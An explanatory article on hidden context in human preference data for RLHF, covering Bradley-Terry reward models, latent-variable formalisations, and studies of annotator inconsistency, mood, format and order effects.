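# Hidden context in human preference data and latent-variable reward models

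## What is hidden context?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training AI systems, chiefly the large language models behind chatbots, on people's judgements of their output. Developers use it when they cannot specify in advance what makes a response good but people can recognise a good one. Annotators, the people who provide these judgements, read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers use many such comparisons to fit a reward model, a network that gives any response a score meant to predict which responses people prefer. They then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly.

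Hidden context is anything that affects an annotator's judgement but that the reward model does not receive as input. It can include an annotator's income, a bad night's sleep, or an unusual reading of the instructions.

### From comparison to trained model

When an annotator compares two responses, the record used for training contains only the prompt, the winning response and the losing response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's conversations with 21 language models. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One response names Jacob Zuma. The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change, so the reader should check a recent source. The annotator preferred the second response.

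Developers often collect more than a choice between two responses, then discard the extra detail. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work, on which annotators could mark how strongly they preferred one response. The developers reduced each mark to a choice between the two responses before fitting the reward model.

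To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring response A to response B is a logistic function of the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

When two responses have equal scores, annotators have a 50% chance of preferring either one. They have a 73% chance of preferring the higher-scoring response when the scores differ by 1, and an 88% chance when they differ by 2. Adding ten points to every score would not change these probabilities, so a score has meaning only relative to other scores for the same prompt.

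The reward model is usually a pretrained language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Developers adjust its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the chosen response scored one point above the other, and 1.31 if it scored one point below. When annotators disagree about a pair, widening the score difference lowers the penalty for some choices and raises it for others. For a single pair considered alone, the total penalty is lowest when the predicted probability of choosing a response equals the share of annotators who chose it, so a 60/40 split produces a score difference of 0.41.

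In the last stage, the chatbot, called the policy, generates responses to sampled prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, because the reward model is only an approximation and some responses score well while serving people badly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Its derivation uses the same Bradley-Terry formula, and it has the same difficulty with hidden context.

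Developers no longer rely on human comparisons alone. In mathematics and programming, they can often use an automatic check to reward a model, although Liu and colleagues consider RLHF still necessary for subjective or context-dependent tasks. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes current training as a mixture that often includes synthetic data generated from written specifications, with human feedback still in "a central role". Outsiders cannot easily establish how large that role is. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists preference data used during reinforcement learning but does not specify whether people or AI systems supplied it, and Lambert regards the balance between the two in the latest models as unknown. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) lists uses of human judgements beyond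 training: safety classifiers, evaluation benchmarks and red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave.

### A formal definition

The Bradley-Terry model allows inconsistent answers, but only those due to chance. Liu and colleagues point out that the standard version assumes all annotators share one preference mechanism. The probability of an answer therefore depends only on the scores of the two options being compared, regardless of who answers or when.

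Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, replace this assumption with a more general one. They write the value of a response a to the person judging it as a utility u(a,z). Here z is a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that stands for the hidden context, and it follows some probability distribution over its possible values. Once z is fixed, so is the choice: the annotator picks the response with the higher utility, and a tie goes either way with equal probability. The chance that a beats b in the pooled data is therefore an average over z:

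p(a,b) = E_z[O(a,b,z)]

where O(a,b,z) equals 1 if u(a,z) is greater than u(b,z), 0 if it is smaller, and 1/2 if the two are equal. To compute p(a,b), one works out which response wins under each value of z and weights the results by how common each value is.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. The company trains it on feedback from its customers, including comparisons between responses that do and don't mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. In the example, 80% of customers have high incomes and prefer the response that leaves the grant out, while 20% have low incomes and prefer the one that includes it. With z standing for income, the formula gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0, so the response without the grant wins 80% of the time. The reward model receives the text of the responses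 and the outcomes of the comparisons, but not the customers' incomes. Training the chatbot on the reward model's scores makes it mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for most customers but a serious loss to the students who needed the money. Counting choices doesn't measure this difference in stakes. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank responses by their Borda count, the average chance of beating the other options, which need not match the ranking by average utility.

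The variable z is hidden when the reward model does not receive it as input, even if someone knows its value. PRISM, for example, includes demographic information about its 1,500 participants. This information is hidden context for a reward model trained on the PRISM text alone, but not for one that also receives it as input.

### Four sources

The grant case is an example of the most familiar category, a population with diverse preferences. Developers pool many annotators' comparisons without names, so the annotator's identity becomes z. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) formalises the same idea by sorting people into user types. Each type follows a Bradley-Terry model with its own reward function, and the population's choice probability is the average over types. The paper also proves that a single Bradley-Terry model cannot in general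 represent such a mixture, even when each individual's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model.

Hidden context also arises when developers merge data that annotators produced under different objectives. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic. Annotators judged about half of its comparisons by which response was more helpful and honest, and the other half by which was more harmless. If a prompt asks for something dangerous, a detailed answer tends to win under the helpfulness instruction and a refusal under the harmlessness instruction. A reward model trained on the merged data has no input that indicates which instruction the annotator followed.

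In that dataset the developers at least knew which instruction applied. Often nobody knows each annotator's objective, because identical instructions can be interpreted differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another actionable. These three are answering different questions, so their disagreement can be mistaken for a clash of values. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that such disagreement calls for repairing the instructions, whereas a real difference in values may call for personalisation.

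Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term partial observability for facts, such as the date, that are available to the annotator but missing from the model's input. An annotator comparing two dinner suggestions might favour the stew in January and the salad in July. If the reward model doesn't receive the date, the same pair of responses will appear to have contradictory outcomes.

The remaining category is irrational and noisy decisions. Here z can be a set of random errors. An annotator has an underlying utility μ(a) for each response but judges by u(a,z) = μ(a) + z(a), where z(a) is an independent draw from a normal distribution. If the errors have a variance of 1, a difference of 1 in underlying utility gives a 76% chance of preferring the better response, close to the 73% of the Bradley-Terry model. Errors from a Gumbel distribution would reproduce the Bradley-Terry formula exactly.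 The randomness that ordinary reward models allow for is therefore a special case of hidden context. z can also include the sources of systematic errors, such as the order of presentation when an annotator tends to favor whichever response appears first and the reward model is not given the order.

### How long the hidden variable lasts

These categories describe where z comes from, but neither they nor the formula specifies how long z keeps its value. The distribution over z gives only how common each value is in the pooled data, not which people it applies to or when. This omission matters a great deal for models that try to infer z from an annotator's past answers.

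A value of z may be a lasting trait, such as income, political outlook or a settled habit of reading "helpful" as "informative". It may be an annotator state, such as mood or tiredness, that lasts only for a session. Or it may differ at every judgement, as when attention slips or one consideration happens to come to mind before another. The source of a value does not determine how long it lasts. An objective, for example, could be an assignment for one afternoon's batch of comparisons or a personal interpretation that an annotator never revises. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on a long line of behavioural research in which people construct preferences on the spot, from whatever seems relevant at the time. Such a preference might last for the session or only for one answer.

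In a hypothetical example, a user writes that they have just been turned down for a job. Response A consoles them, and response B sets out what to do next. One hundred annotators each judge this pair ten times over several sessions, and 600 of the 1,000 answers favour A. At least three quite different situations could produce that total.

- Sixty of the annotators are people who always prefer consolation, and forty are people who always prefer practical advice.
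- Every annotator prefers consolation when in low spirits and advice otherwise, and low spirits prevail in 60% of sessions.
- Every annotator finds A slightly better, by a score difference of 0.41, and each answer is a fresh draw with a 60% chance of favouring A.

An ordinary reward model fitted to the pooled answers gives the same score difference, 0.41, in each situation, but the best way for the chatbot to respond differs. If the split comes from lasting traits, a chatbot that always consoles will keep disappointing the same forty people, and it would do better to find out who they are. If the split comes from mood, everyone is sometimes badly served, and an annotator's answers from last week are a poor guide to what that person wants today. If each answer varies randomly around a shared opinion, A is the better response for everybody, and personalising would not help.

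Repeated judgements can distinguish the three. The table gives the chance that two answers about this pair agree, assuming that annotators do not remember their earlier choices and that moods in separate sessions are independent. The 52% figure is the chance that two unrelated answers match, 0.6² + 0.4².

| What z is | Same annotator, same session | Same annotator, different sessions | Two different annotators |
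|---|---|---|---|
| A lasting trait | 100% | 100% | 52% |
| A state that lasts a session | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Something new at every judgement | 52% | 52% | 52% |

The column for two different annotators has the same value in every row. A dataset in which each annotator judges this pair once therefore cannot distinguish the three situations, however large it is. Real annotators are presumably a mixture of all three, which would put the figures somewhere in between.

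The equivalence is much older than RLHF. In 1927 the psychologist Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, proposed an equation that converts the proportion of times people judge one item better than another into a distance on a scale. He derived it for a single observer who compares the same items repeatedly and whose impressions vary each time. He then applied it to a group whose members each compare every pair once, which required an extra assumption about how impressions vary across the group. He thought this assumption was safe for things like handwriting specimens unless prejudices for or against particular features split the group, as they do with the sixty consolers and forty advisers.

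Thurstone also noted that a judge in a generous mood may see more merit than usual in one specimen of handwriting, but will probably see more in the other too. In the notation above, a mood that adds the same amount to u(a,z) and u(b,z) leaves their difference unchanged, so it does not affect the choice. Mood acts as hidden context in a comparison only if it favours one response over the other, as low spirits do in the job example.

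To distinguish traits from states, researchers would need only a label for the annotator and a time for each answer. The label is useful even without the times. Shirali and colleagues prove that no number of anonymous comparisons is enough to learn the average reward across user types. They then construct a partial correction to DPO that requires only that each comparison be paired with another by the same person. The correction assumes that the person's type is the same in both comparisons.

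## Does the same person give the same answer twice?

Developers rarely ask an annotator to judge the same item again, so most preference datasets cannot be used to check whether people repeat their answers. Ghafouri and colleagues found two datasets that offer some evidence. In PRISM, participants score language models' responses on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators score prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. Both datasets identify who gave each score, and both include people who scored the same or very similar material more than once.

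These are scores for single items, whereas reward models usually learn from comparisons. A person can give different scores the second time and still prefer the same response. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), people scored the contributions of 50 research papers twice, section by section, and their rankings were more consistent than their exact scores.

### Similar prompts, different scores

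To find near-repeats, Ghafouri and colleagues used a small language model to convert each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as a perfect match. In PRISM, they kept pairs of prompts that the same annotator had scored and that had a similarity of at least 0.9. PluriHarms annotators never saw an identical prompt twice, so they used a threshold of 0.7 there. They called a pair inconsistent if the annotator's two scores differed by 15 points or more, roughly one standard deviation of the score differences in both datasets. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

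The PluriHarms total comes from only seven pairs of prompts, each with scores from 90 to 100 annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four pairs differ in ways that should affect the score. In one, both prompts ask for a story about children tormenting a stray cat, but the second also asks for injuries and a slow decline. An annotator who scores the crueller story 20 points higher is reading carefully, but the difference still counts as one of the 240 cases. Based on the definitions and percentages in the paper's appendix, about 106 of the 240 cases are large differences in the direction the researchers expected.

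The other three pairs are a fairer test, because the researchers considered the two prompts in each pair to be the same request in different words. An annotator's two scores differed by more than 15 points in 82 of 281 cases (29%), and by more than 30 points in 47 (17%). In the most extreme case, an annotator gave 100 to a prompt asking how to override a nuclear reactor's control systems while ignoring alarms, and 0 to one asking how to raise the reactor's output while suppressing automatic shutdown. But the average scores for these prompts were 79.6 and 64.7, so many annotators may have seen a difference in danger that the researchers did not.

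A pair about reverse-engineering an app produced a different pattern. Its two versions had almost equal averages, 48.2 and 49.3, but 22% of annotators moved by more than 30 points between them. Some moved up and others down, so the changes nearly cancelled out, and someone looking only at the averages would have concluded that the wording made no difference.

Whether 15 points is a large change is also debatable. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored texts for subjectivity. Their scores changed even on texts where they had originally agreed, mostly by up to 25 points, which the researchers considered reasonable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), Qiu, Hu and colleagues asked people to rate the similarity of two chatbot responses on a five-point scale, then repeated some pairs after a long delay with the order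 reversed. Of 24 repeated ratings of overall similarity, 16 were identical and the other eight moved by one point. The researchers describe this as high stability, but one point is a quarter of the scale's range, so a third of these repeats would count as inconsistent under a proportional version of the 15-point rule.

### How 20% and 56% can both be right

Ghafouri and colleagues also calculated the share of inconsistent pairs for each annotator. The median share was 36.7% in PluriHarms, close to the pooled rate, and 56.4% in PRISM, almost three times the pooled rate of 20%.

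The two PRISM figures are compatible in principle, because a pooled rate weights every pair equally, while a median weights every person equally. Suppose two annotators each supply 40 pairs, 5 of them inconsistent, and three others each supply 5 pairs, 3 of them inconsistent. Then 19 of the 95 pooled pairs (20%) are inconsistent, but the median annotator's rate is 60%.

The median of 56.4% probably comes from a much larger pool of pairs. In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues repeat the PRISM count at the same similarity threshold on 43,933 pairs and find 54.9% inconsistent. The median fits this pool much better than the 683 pairs, and so does the average score difference they report for PRISM, 23.7 points. If four-fifths of the 683 pairs differed by less than 15 points, the rest would need to differ by nearly 60 points on average to produce that average difference.

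The larger pool appears to match prompts but not responses. PRISM participants score several models' responses to the same prompt, so many of these pairs may contain a good response and a bad one, which should get different scores. Even among the 136 inconsistent pairs in the smaller set, only 65 had identical responses. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the typical PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores on more than half of similar prompts, but the 56.4% figure is weak support for this if the responses differed.

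### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues trace the study of unstable survey answers to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to several political questions correlated only weakly with their own later answers. Many seemed to have no opinion on the issue but answered anyway. Such an answer is called a non-attitude. Later researchers suggested that people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding a "don't know" option can greatly change the distribution of answers, and non-attitudes predict neither a person's behaviour nor their views on related questions.

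The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct their preferences on the spot because they have no complete ranking of the options in mind. The wording of a question can influence which considerations they use. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a "90% survival rate" than when told it has a "10% mortality rate", although the two descriptions are equivalent.

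People's preferences can also depend on how they are asked to express them. Lichtenstein and Slovic found in 1971 that people sometimes choose one option over another but give the rejected option a higher value when they value each separately. An annotator might likewise form a preference differently when choosing between two responses than when scoring one, so the instability of PRISM scores may not apply to comparisons.

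A constructed preference can look like noise because both make a person's answers vary. The random variation in the Bradley-Terry model is unrelated to anything a researcher could record and averages out over enough answers, but a constructed preference varies for a reason. One PRISM annotator gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral response about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the response could seem either balanced or evasive, depending on what the annotator had in mind. If so, each score accurately expresses how the annotator values the response under one interpretation, which is z in the notation u(a,z), and anyone who knew z could predict the score.

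Averaging does not remove this kind of variation when the same influence affects every annotator. If the instructions warned them all to look out for evasive answers, their scores for the Kanye West answer would probably all drop. Collecting more scores under the same instructions would make the average more precise but would not reverse the drop.

Ghafouri and colleagues therefore recommend treating weak preferences and non-attitudes differently. They accept that an annotator who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. A 75% rate corresponds to a score difference of 1.1 in the Bradley-Terry model. They would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, because those answers carry no information about what the person values.

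### Forty-four identical repeats

For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs to those in which the prompt, the response and the model that wrote it were the same. This left 44 pairs, whose scores differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35. They then judged what kind of answer each pair represented.

| Category | Pairs | Example | Scores from one annotator |
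|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | The neutral answer about Kanye West | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact, such as careless reading | 4 (9%) | A response that only repeated the user's prompt | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63 and 85 |

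Every pair in the table was included because its scores differed by at least 15 points, so the 57% figure does not estimate how common non-attitudes are in PRISM. Calculating a test-retest rate would also require the number of identical repeats on which the scores stayed close. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that their selection prevents them from estimating base rates.

The categories also depend on the researchers' judgement about what kind of content the annotator was scoring, whether the response was clearly good or bad, and whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about it. They decided that nobody could have a stable preference about a routine greeting, and classified all 18 pairs with generic content as non-attitudes. They cite the strong association between content and category as evidence that the categories are meaningful, but they had assigned the categories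 partly by content. They also concede that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce identical scores.

The same text can also appear in different situations. PRISM participants score each turn within a conversation, often with other responses on the screen. One annotator gave scores of 100 and 50 to the same "You're welcome" message after thanking a model for advice. The scores may have reflected the advice that came before the message. Similarly, a standard greeting may look worse beside a warmer one than beside a rude one. If the annotator was responding to the conversation or to the competing responses, the scores contain hidden context and should not be called non-attitudes.

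Inattention could also explain the inconsistencies. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks and score unambiguous items consistently, and that they are related to wording and content. This makes general carelessness less likely, but it doesn't rule out lapses on particular items, since a person can pass an attention check and still hurry through a greeting. People probably concentrate least on dull content, where the researchers also found the largest average differences.

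### Do inconsistent annotators judge harm differently?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that random errors in PluriHarms do not cancel out across annotators, because the less consistent half of annotators were also more lenient. The more consistent half gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

To see how this could affect a small annotation project, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took the majority verdict, with a score of 50 dividing harmful from harmless. They report that removing the less consistent annotators flips the verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

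These results use a different definition of inconsistency, which involves no repeated items. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For each annotator, the researchers divided the variance of the scores within a theme by the variance expected from a random selection of that person's scores. They counted a higher ratio as greater inconsistency.

Prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. An annotator who gives 20 to a mild question about self-harm and 90 to a dangerous one has a higher variance on that theme than an annotator who gives both 90. The variance may therefore partly reflect whether people assess each request or condemn the whole topic. People who condemn whole topics would also tend to give higher harm scores, which could explain some of the 13-point gap even if everyone's preferences are stable.

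The flipped verdicts are also hard to interpret because some may come simply from using a different half of the annotators. The appendix reports 17 prompts whose verdict changed when only the more consistent annotators took part, and 11 when only the less consistent ones did.

The analysis suggests that developers could not solve the problem by screening out a recognisable group of annotators. Age, education, income, politics and the other recorded traits explained almost none of the variation in the ratio. The theme explained more of the variation than the annotator did, so an annotator who seems consistent on one topic may not be consistent on another.

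### Repeated comparisons

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) directly tested people's choices between chatbot responses. Participants supplied queries from their own ChatGPT histories. A model wrote two responses to each query, one with access to stored information about the participant and one without. The participant then said which response they preferred, and whether strongly or slightly, or marked the two as about the same.

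Ten participants returned three days later and repeated a total of 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 (68.0%). Agreement was 73.9% (34 of 46) when the original preference was strong and 58.6% (17 of 29) when it was slight. The researchers considered the slight preferences too unreliable to use when testing their reward model.

This is the closest match to the data that reward models learn from, but it is very small. The 75 repeats came from only ten people, and even if they were independent, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 77%. The difference between strong and slight preferences could be chance. Moving to "about the same" also counted as disagreement, so the 32% that disagreed were not all reversals. Still, each person judged the same responses to their own query both times, so agreement would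 have been 100% if their choices had depended only on lasting traits.

Larger studies have instead asked people to choose between hypothetical patients who need a kidney transplant. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) showed participants pairs of patients described by features such as years of life gained and time on the waiting list, and asked who should receive the only available kidney. Participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six comparisons appeared in every session, but the order of the patients and features varied so that people would be less likely to recognise them.

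In the larger of the two experiments, 52 participants compared patients. They made their usual choice at least 99% of the time on comparisons where nearly everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time on contested ones. Only five participants gave the same answer every time on all six comparisons.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar study of 404 people who completed three to five sessions and passed every attention check. On average, participants went against their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient.

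The kidney studies measure how often people make their usual choice, whereas the chatbot study measures how often two answers agree. To make them comparable, the table converts the kidney results into agreement rates. For example, if someone makes their usual choice 80% of the time, and each answer is independent, the chance that two answers agree is 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. The conversion assumes that everyone is equally stable. Differences between people would make the agreement somewhat higher.

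| Study | People | Period | Usual choice | Two answers agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, chatbot responses | 10 | 3 days | not measured | 68% |
| Boerstler and colleagues, uncontested kidney choices | 52 | 2 weeks | 99% or more | 98–99% |
| Boerstler and colleagues, contested kidney choices | 52 | 2 weeks | 86–88% | 76–79% |
| Keswani and colleagues, all six kidney choices | 404 | up to 2 weeks | 80–94% | 68–89% |

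On the hardest kidney comparisons, then, people gave the same answer twice about as often as the ten chatbot users did. This may be a coincidence, because the tasks were quite different. The kidney participants chose between patients described by a short list of features and could not declare a tie, while the chatbot users chose between two long pieces of text. But people in all three studies often changed their answers when the choice was difficult, and people in the two kidney studies seldom did when it was easy.

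The kidney results also provide better evidence about inattention. Boerstler and colleagues excluded sessions in which a participant failed an attention check. In the larger experiment they also asked people to confirm each choice, and participants went back to change it less than 2% of the time, so accidental clicks cannot explain much of the instability. On contested comparisons, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, whereas careless people would more likely have been quick. For one pair of patients, the unusual answer took 13.7 seconds on average and the usual answer took 9.1.

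If people change their minds mainly on close calls, the ordinary reward model may already account for much of the variation. Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability is not just random noise, because it increases with the difficulty of the comparison, the number of features a person considers and the time spent deliberating. But the Bradley-Terry model, which ordinary reward models use, also predicts more reversals when two options have similar scores. In that model, an 86% chance of making the usual choice corresponds to a score difference of 1.8.

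Changes over time are harder to explain with that model. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each participant's choices in each session, then checked how often two sessions' models made the same prediction. Agreement declined as the interval between sessions grew, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). If every answer were an independent draw around fixed scores, the interval would not affect agreement. Some participants seem to have changed how they decided, for instance by relying increasingly on the features they cared about most. The researchers could not tell whether these people were forming a more settled view or taking a shortcut, possibly because of fatigue.

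Lasting differences between people remain visible despite these changes. Boerstler and colleagues also fitted models to individual sessions, and in the larger experiment two models of the same person made the same prediction about 80% of the time, compared with 73% for models of two different people. For a simulated participant who followed one fixed rule, the figure was 89%, so fitting models to limited data produces about 11% disagreement on its own. People were therefore modestly more consistent with themselves than with each other. The true difference is probably larger, because the comparisons between people used models fitted to all of their sessions, which reduces the error from limited data.

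None of these figures separates the effect of a state that lasts for a session from randomness in each answer. Keswani and colleagues showed each repeated comparison twice per session, and so did Boerstler and colleagues in their larger experiment, but the main measure of stability in both studies combines repeats within a session with repeats across sessions. Ghafouri and colleagues propose that developers routinely repeat 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, and estimate that a 5% repeat rate would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They would accept repeats in a later session, or in the same session if enough other items came in between. Developers who analysed the two kinds separately could see whether annotators who give consistent answers within a session still do so days later.

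## Do mood, tiredness and setting change what annotators prefer?

An annotator who gives consistent answers within a session but different ones days later may be responding to something about the session, such as their mood, their tiredness or how the task looks on the screen. Experiments show that the format of a task and the order of its items can change people's judgements. There is much less evidence about mood and tiredness, and the most detailed hypothesis about how they could distort a reward model hasn't been tested.

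### The strain hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that sustained stress leads annotators to favour responses that acknowledge feelings immediately, validate them unconditionally and are slow to reach practical advice. For example, given the message from the user who was turned down for a job, a strained annotator would be more likely to choose consolation. If many annotators work under similar strain, their preferences would shift in the same direction, and the reward model would learn the shift as part of response quality.

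The hypothesis draws on studies of how people use their current feelings as information about whatever they are evaluating, and on attachment theory, which holds that distressed people seek closeness and reassurance. Neither concerns choices between chatbot responses.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe two ways the strain could arise. A company may ask the same people to label violent or abusive material for a safety filter and to compare chatbot responses. Distress from the labelling could then affect the comparisons, which would make an annotator's choices depend on earlier assignments. The comparisons themselves can also involve prompts about self-harm, abuse or violence, which would make an annotator's choices drift within a session as distressing prompts accumulate.

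Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence that preference annotators underwent such a change, or that it entered any model's training data. Journalists and researchers have documented strain mainly among content moderators and safety labellers, who have described repeated exposure to disturbing material, high workloads and little psychological support. There is little public information on how many of these workers also compare chatbot responses.

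Of the five predictions in the paper, only one is about annotators: their preference for unconditional validation should grow with their cumulative exposure to distressing content. Testing it requires annotation companies' internal records. The other four are about finished chatbots:

- The validating style should be strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and weakest on factual questions.
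- Models whose annotators worked under different conditions should differ most on emotional prompts.
- Affected models should give distressed users much more validation than redirection towards advice or other help.
- When a prompt falls between a safety refusal and emotional support, such as a mention of suicidal thoughts, affected models should lean towards support.

A chatbot could show all four patterns for other reasons, such as its developer wanting a warmer product. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk accept this, and they designed their proposed pilot study only to check whether their measures of style work. The pilot would compare three versions of the openly available model Tülu 3 8B. OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied the preference ratings for the new comparisons in Tülu's training data, so the pilot could detect the validating style even though no strained person had judged those comparisons.

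### What a small shift could do

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use illustrative figures to show how a shift could reach a chatbot. Suppose that annotators would normally split evenly between a consoling response and a practical one. Now suppose that 20% of the labels come from annotators in a shifted state, which raises their chance of choosing consolation by 15 percentage points. The pooled probability of choosing consolation is then

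0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.53

In the Bradley-Terry model, a 53% chance corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. Without the shift, the difference would be zero.

During reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the chatbot close to its starting point. Developers usually base it on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With a KL penalty of strength λ, the ideal policy multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(r/λ), where r is the response's score, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A change of Δr in the score difference therefore multiplies the odds of the favoured response by e^(Δr/λ).

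Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk do not specify λ. If it is 0.1, the odds of the consoling response rise by a factor of e^1.2, or about 3.3. A chatbot that would otherwise produce the two responses equally often would give the consoling one 77% of the time. If λ is 0.5, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.27, and it would give the consoling response 56% of the time.

None of these inputs was measured. If 10% of labels came from annotators in a shifted state, the shift was 10 points and λ was 0.1, the odds of the consoling response would rise by a factor of 1.5. The formula also amplifies ordinary preferences, so a small shift makes the most difference when two responses are nearly tied. If annotators normally preferred the practical response by 60 to 40, the same three-point shift would raise the consoling response's share only from 1.7% to 5.6%. Real training may also stop well short of the ideal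 policy. But a shift that recurs across thousands of emotional prompts would give one style of response a small advantage on each of them.

### When the effects would average out

The effects of annotators' states would tend to cancel out if they were independent across people and over time and had no overall direction. If tiredness made some annotators favour consolation and others favour advice to the same extent, collecting more labels would bring the pooled probability closer to 0.50. If tiredness usually shifted preferences towards consolation, more labels would not remove the shift, even if each annotator's state were independent of everyone else's.

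Annotators who share an employer, a schedule or a batch of distressing prompts may be in similar states, so their answers partly duplicate each other. Statisticians account for this by dividing the number of answers by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 annotators who each give one answer and work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1. The divisor is 20.9, so the answers contain about as much information as 48 independent ones.

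The expected shift is still three points, because correlation changes neither the share of labels affected nor the size of the effect. But correlation makes the shift harder to detect. The standard error of the pooled percentage is 1.6 points with 1,000 independent answers and 7.2 points with 48. A dataset collected in one unusually stressful week could also contain a large shift, even if good and bad weeks balance out over a year. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF annotators.

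Developers might not notice the problem when they evaluate the reward model. They usually test it on comparisons held out from training. If the same strained annotators made those comparisons, a reward model that had learned the shift would predict them better than one that had not.

### Format and order

Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, provide the clearest experimental evidence that setting matters. They converted 100 pairs of responses from PRISM to speech and randomly assigned people to read or hear them. After exclusions, 94 people remained. Most judged 20 pairs each, and about nine people scored each response in each format. By average score, readers and listeners preferred the same response in only 53 of the 100 pairs, which is close to chance.

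Sampling noise accounts for some of the mismatch. Two groups of nine readers would also disagree on some close pairs, and readers and listeners agreed more often when both groups had a clear favourite. But the statistical model fitted the data significantly better when it allowed the effect of format to vary by prompt, so noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The preferred response changed on 68% of prompts that made sense only with the earlier conversation, compared with 35% of self-contained prompts.

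The effect of reading rather than listening varied in direction from prompt to prompt, so developers could not fix it with a single correction. Extra length raised readers' scores about 40% more than listeners' scores, and this difference was more consistent. If a company trains a voice assistant on preferences between written responses, format is hidden context that is the same for every annotator.

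The layout of the task can matter too. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which annotators decided whether tweets contained hate speech or offensive language. Annotators marked 40.0% of tweets as offensive when both questions were on one screen, compared with 33.8% under another arrangement of the same questions.

An experiment in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) isolated the effect of item order. In it, 240 workers scored the same five items, with two workers for each of the 120 possible orders. The two worst items received lower scores when they appeared later, while the best item received somewhat higher scores. The researchers suggest that people avoid extreme scores until they have seen the range of items. This effect changes the gaps between scores more than the ranking of the items, so it may matter less for comparisons,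 in which annotators see both options before answering.

Annotators may also score a text by contrast with the ones they have just read. One annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* reported giving lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective texts in a row. This is only one person's impression, but each annotator saw the texts in a different random order, so such effects could contribute to disagreement between annotators.

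The effect of order within a pair seems to depend on how the responses are presented. Broukhim and colleagues presented responses one after the other, and people gave the second slightly higher scores. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) found no tendency to choose either position when responses were shown side by side. Randomising the order prevents any response from benefiting systematically, but order can still add variation to individual answers.

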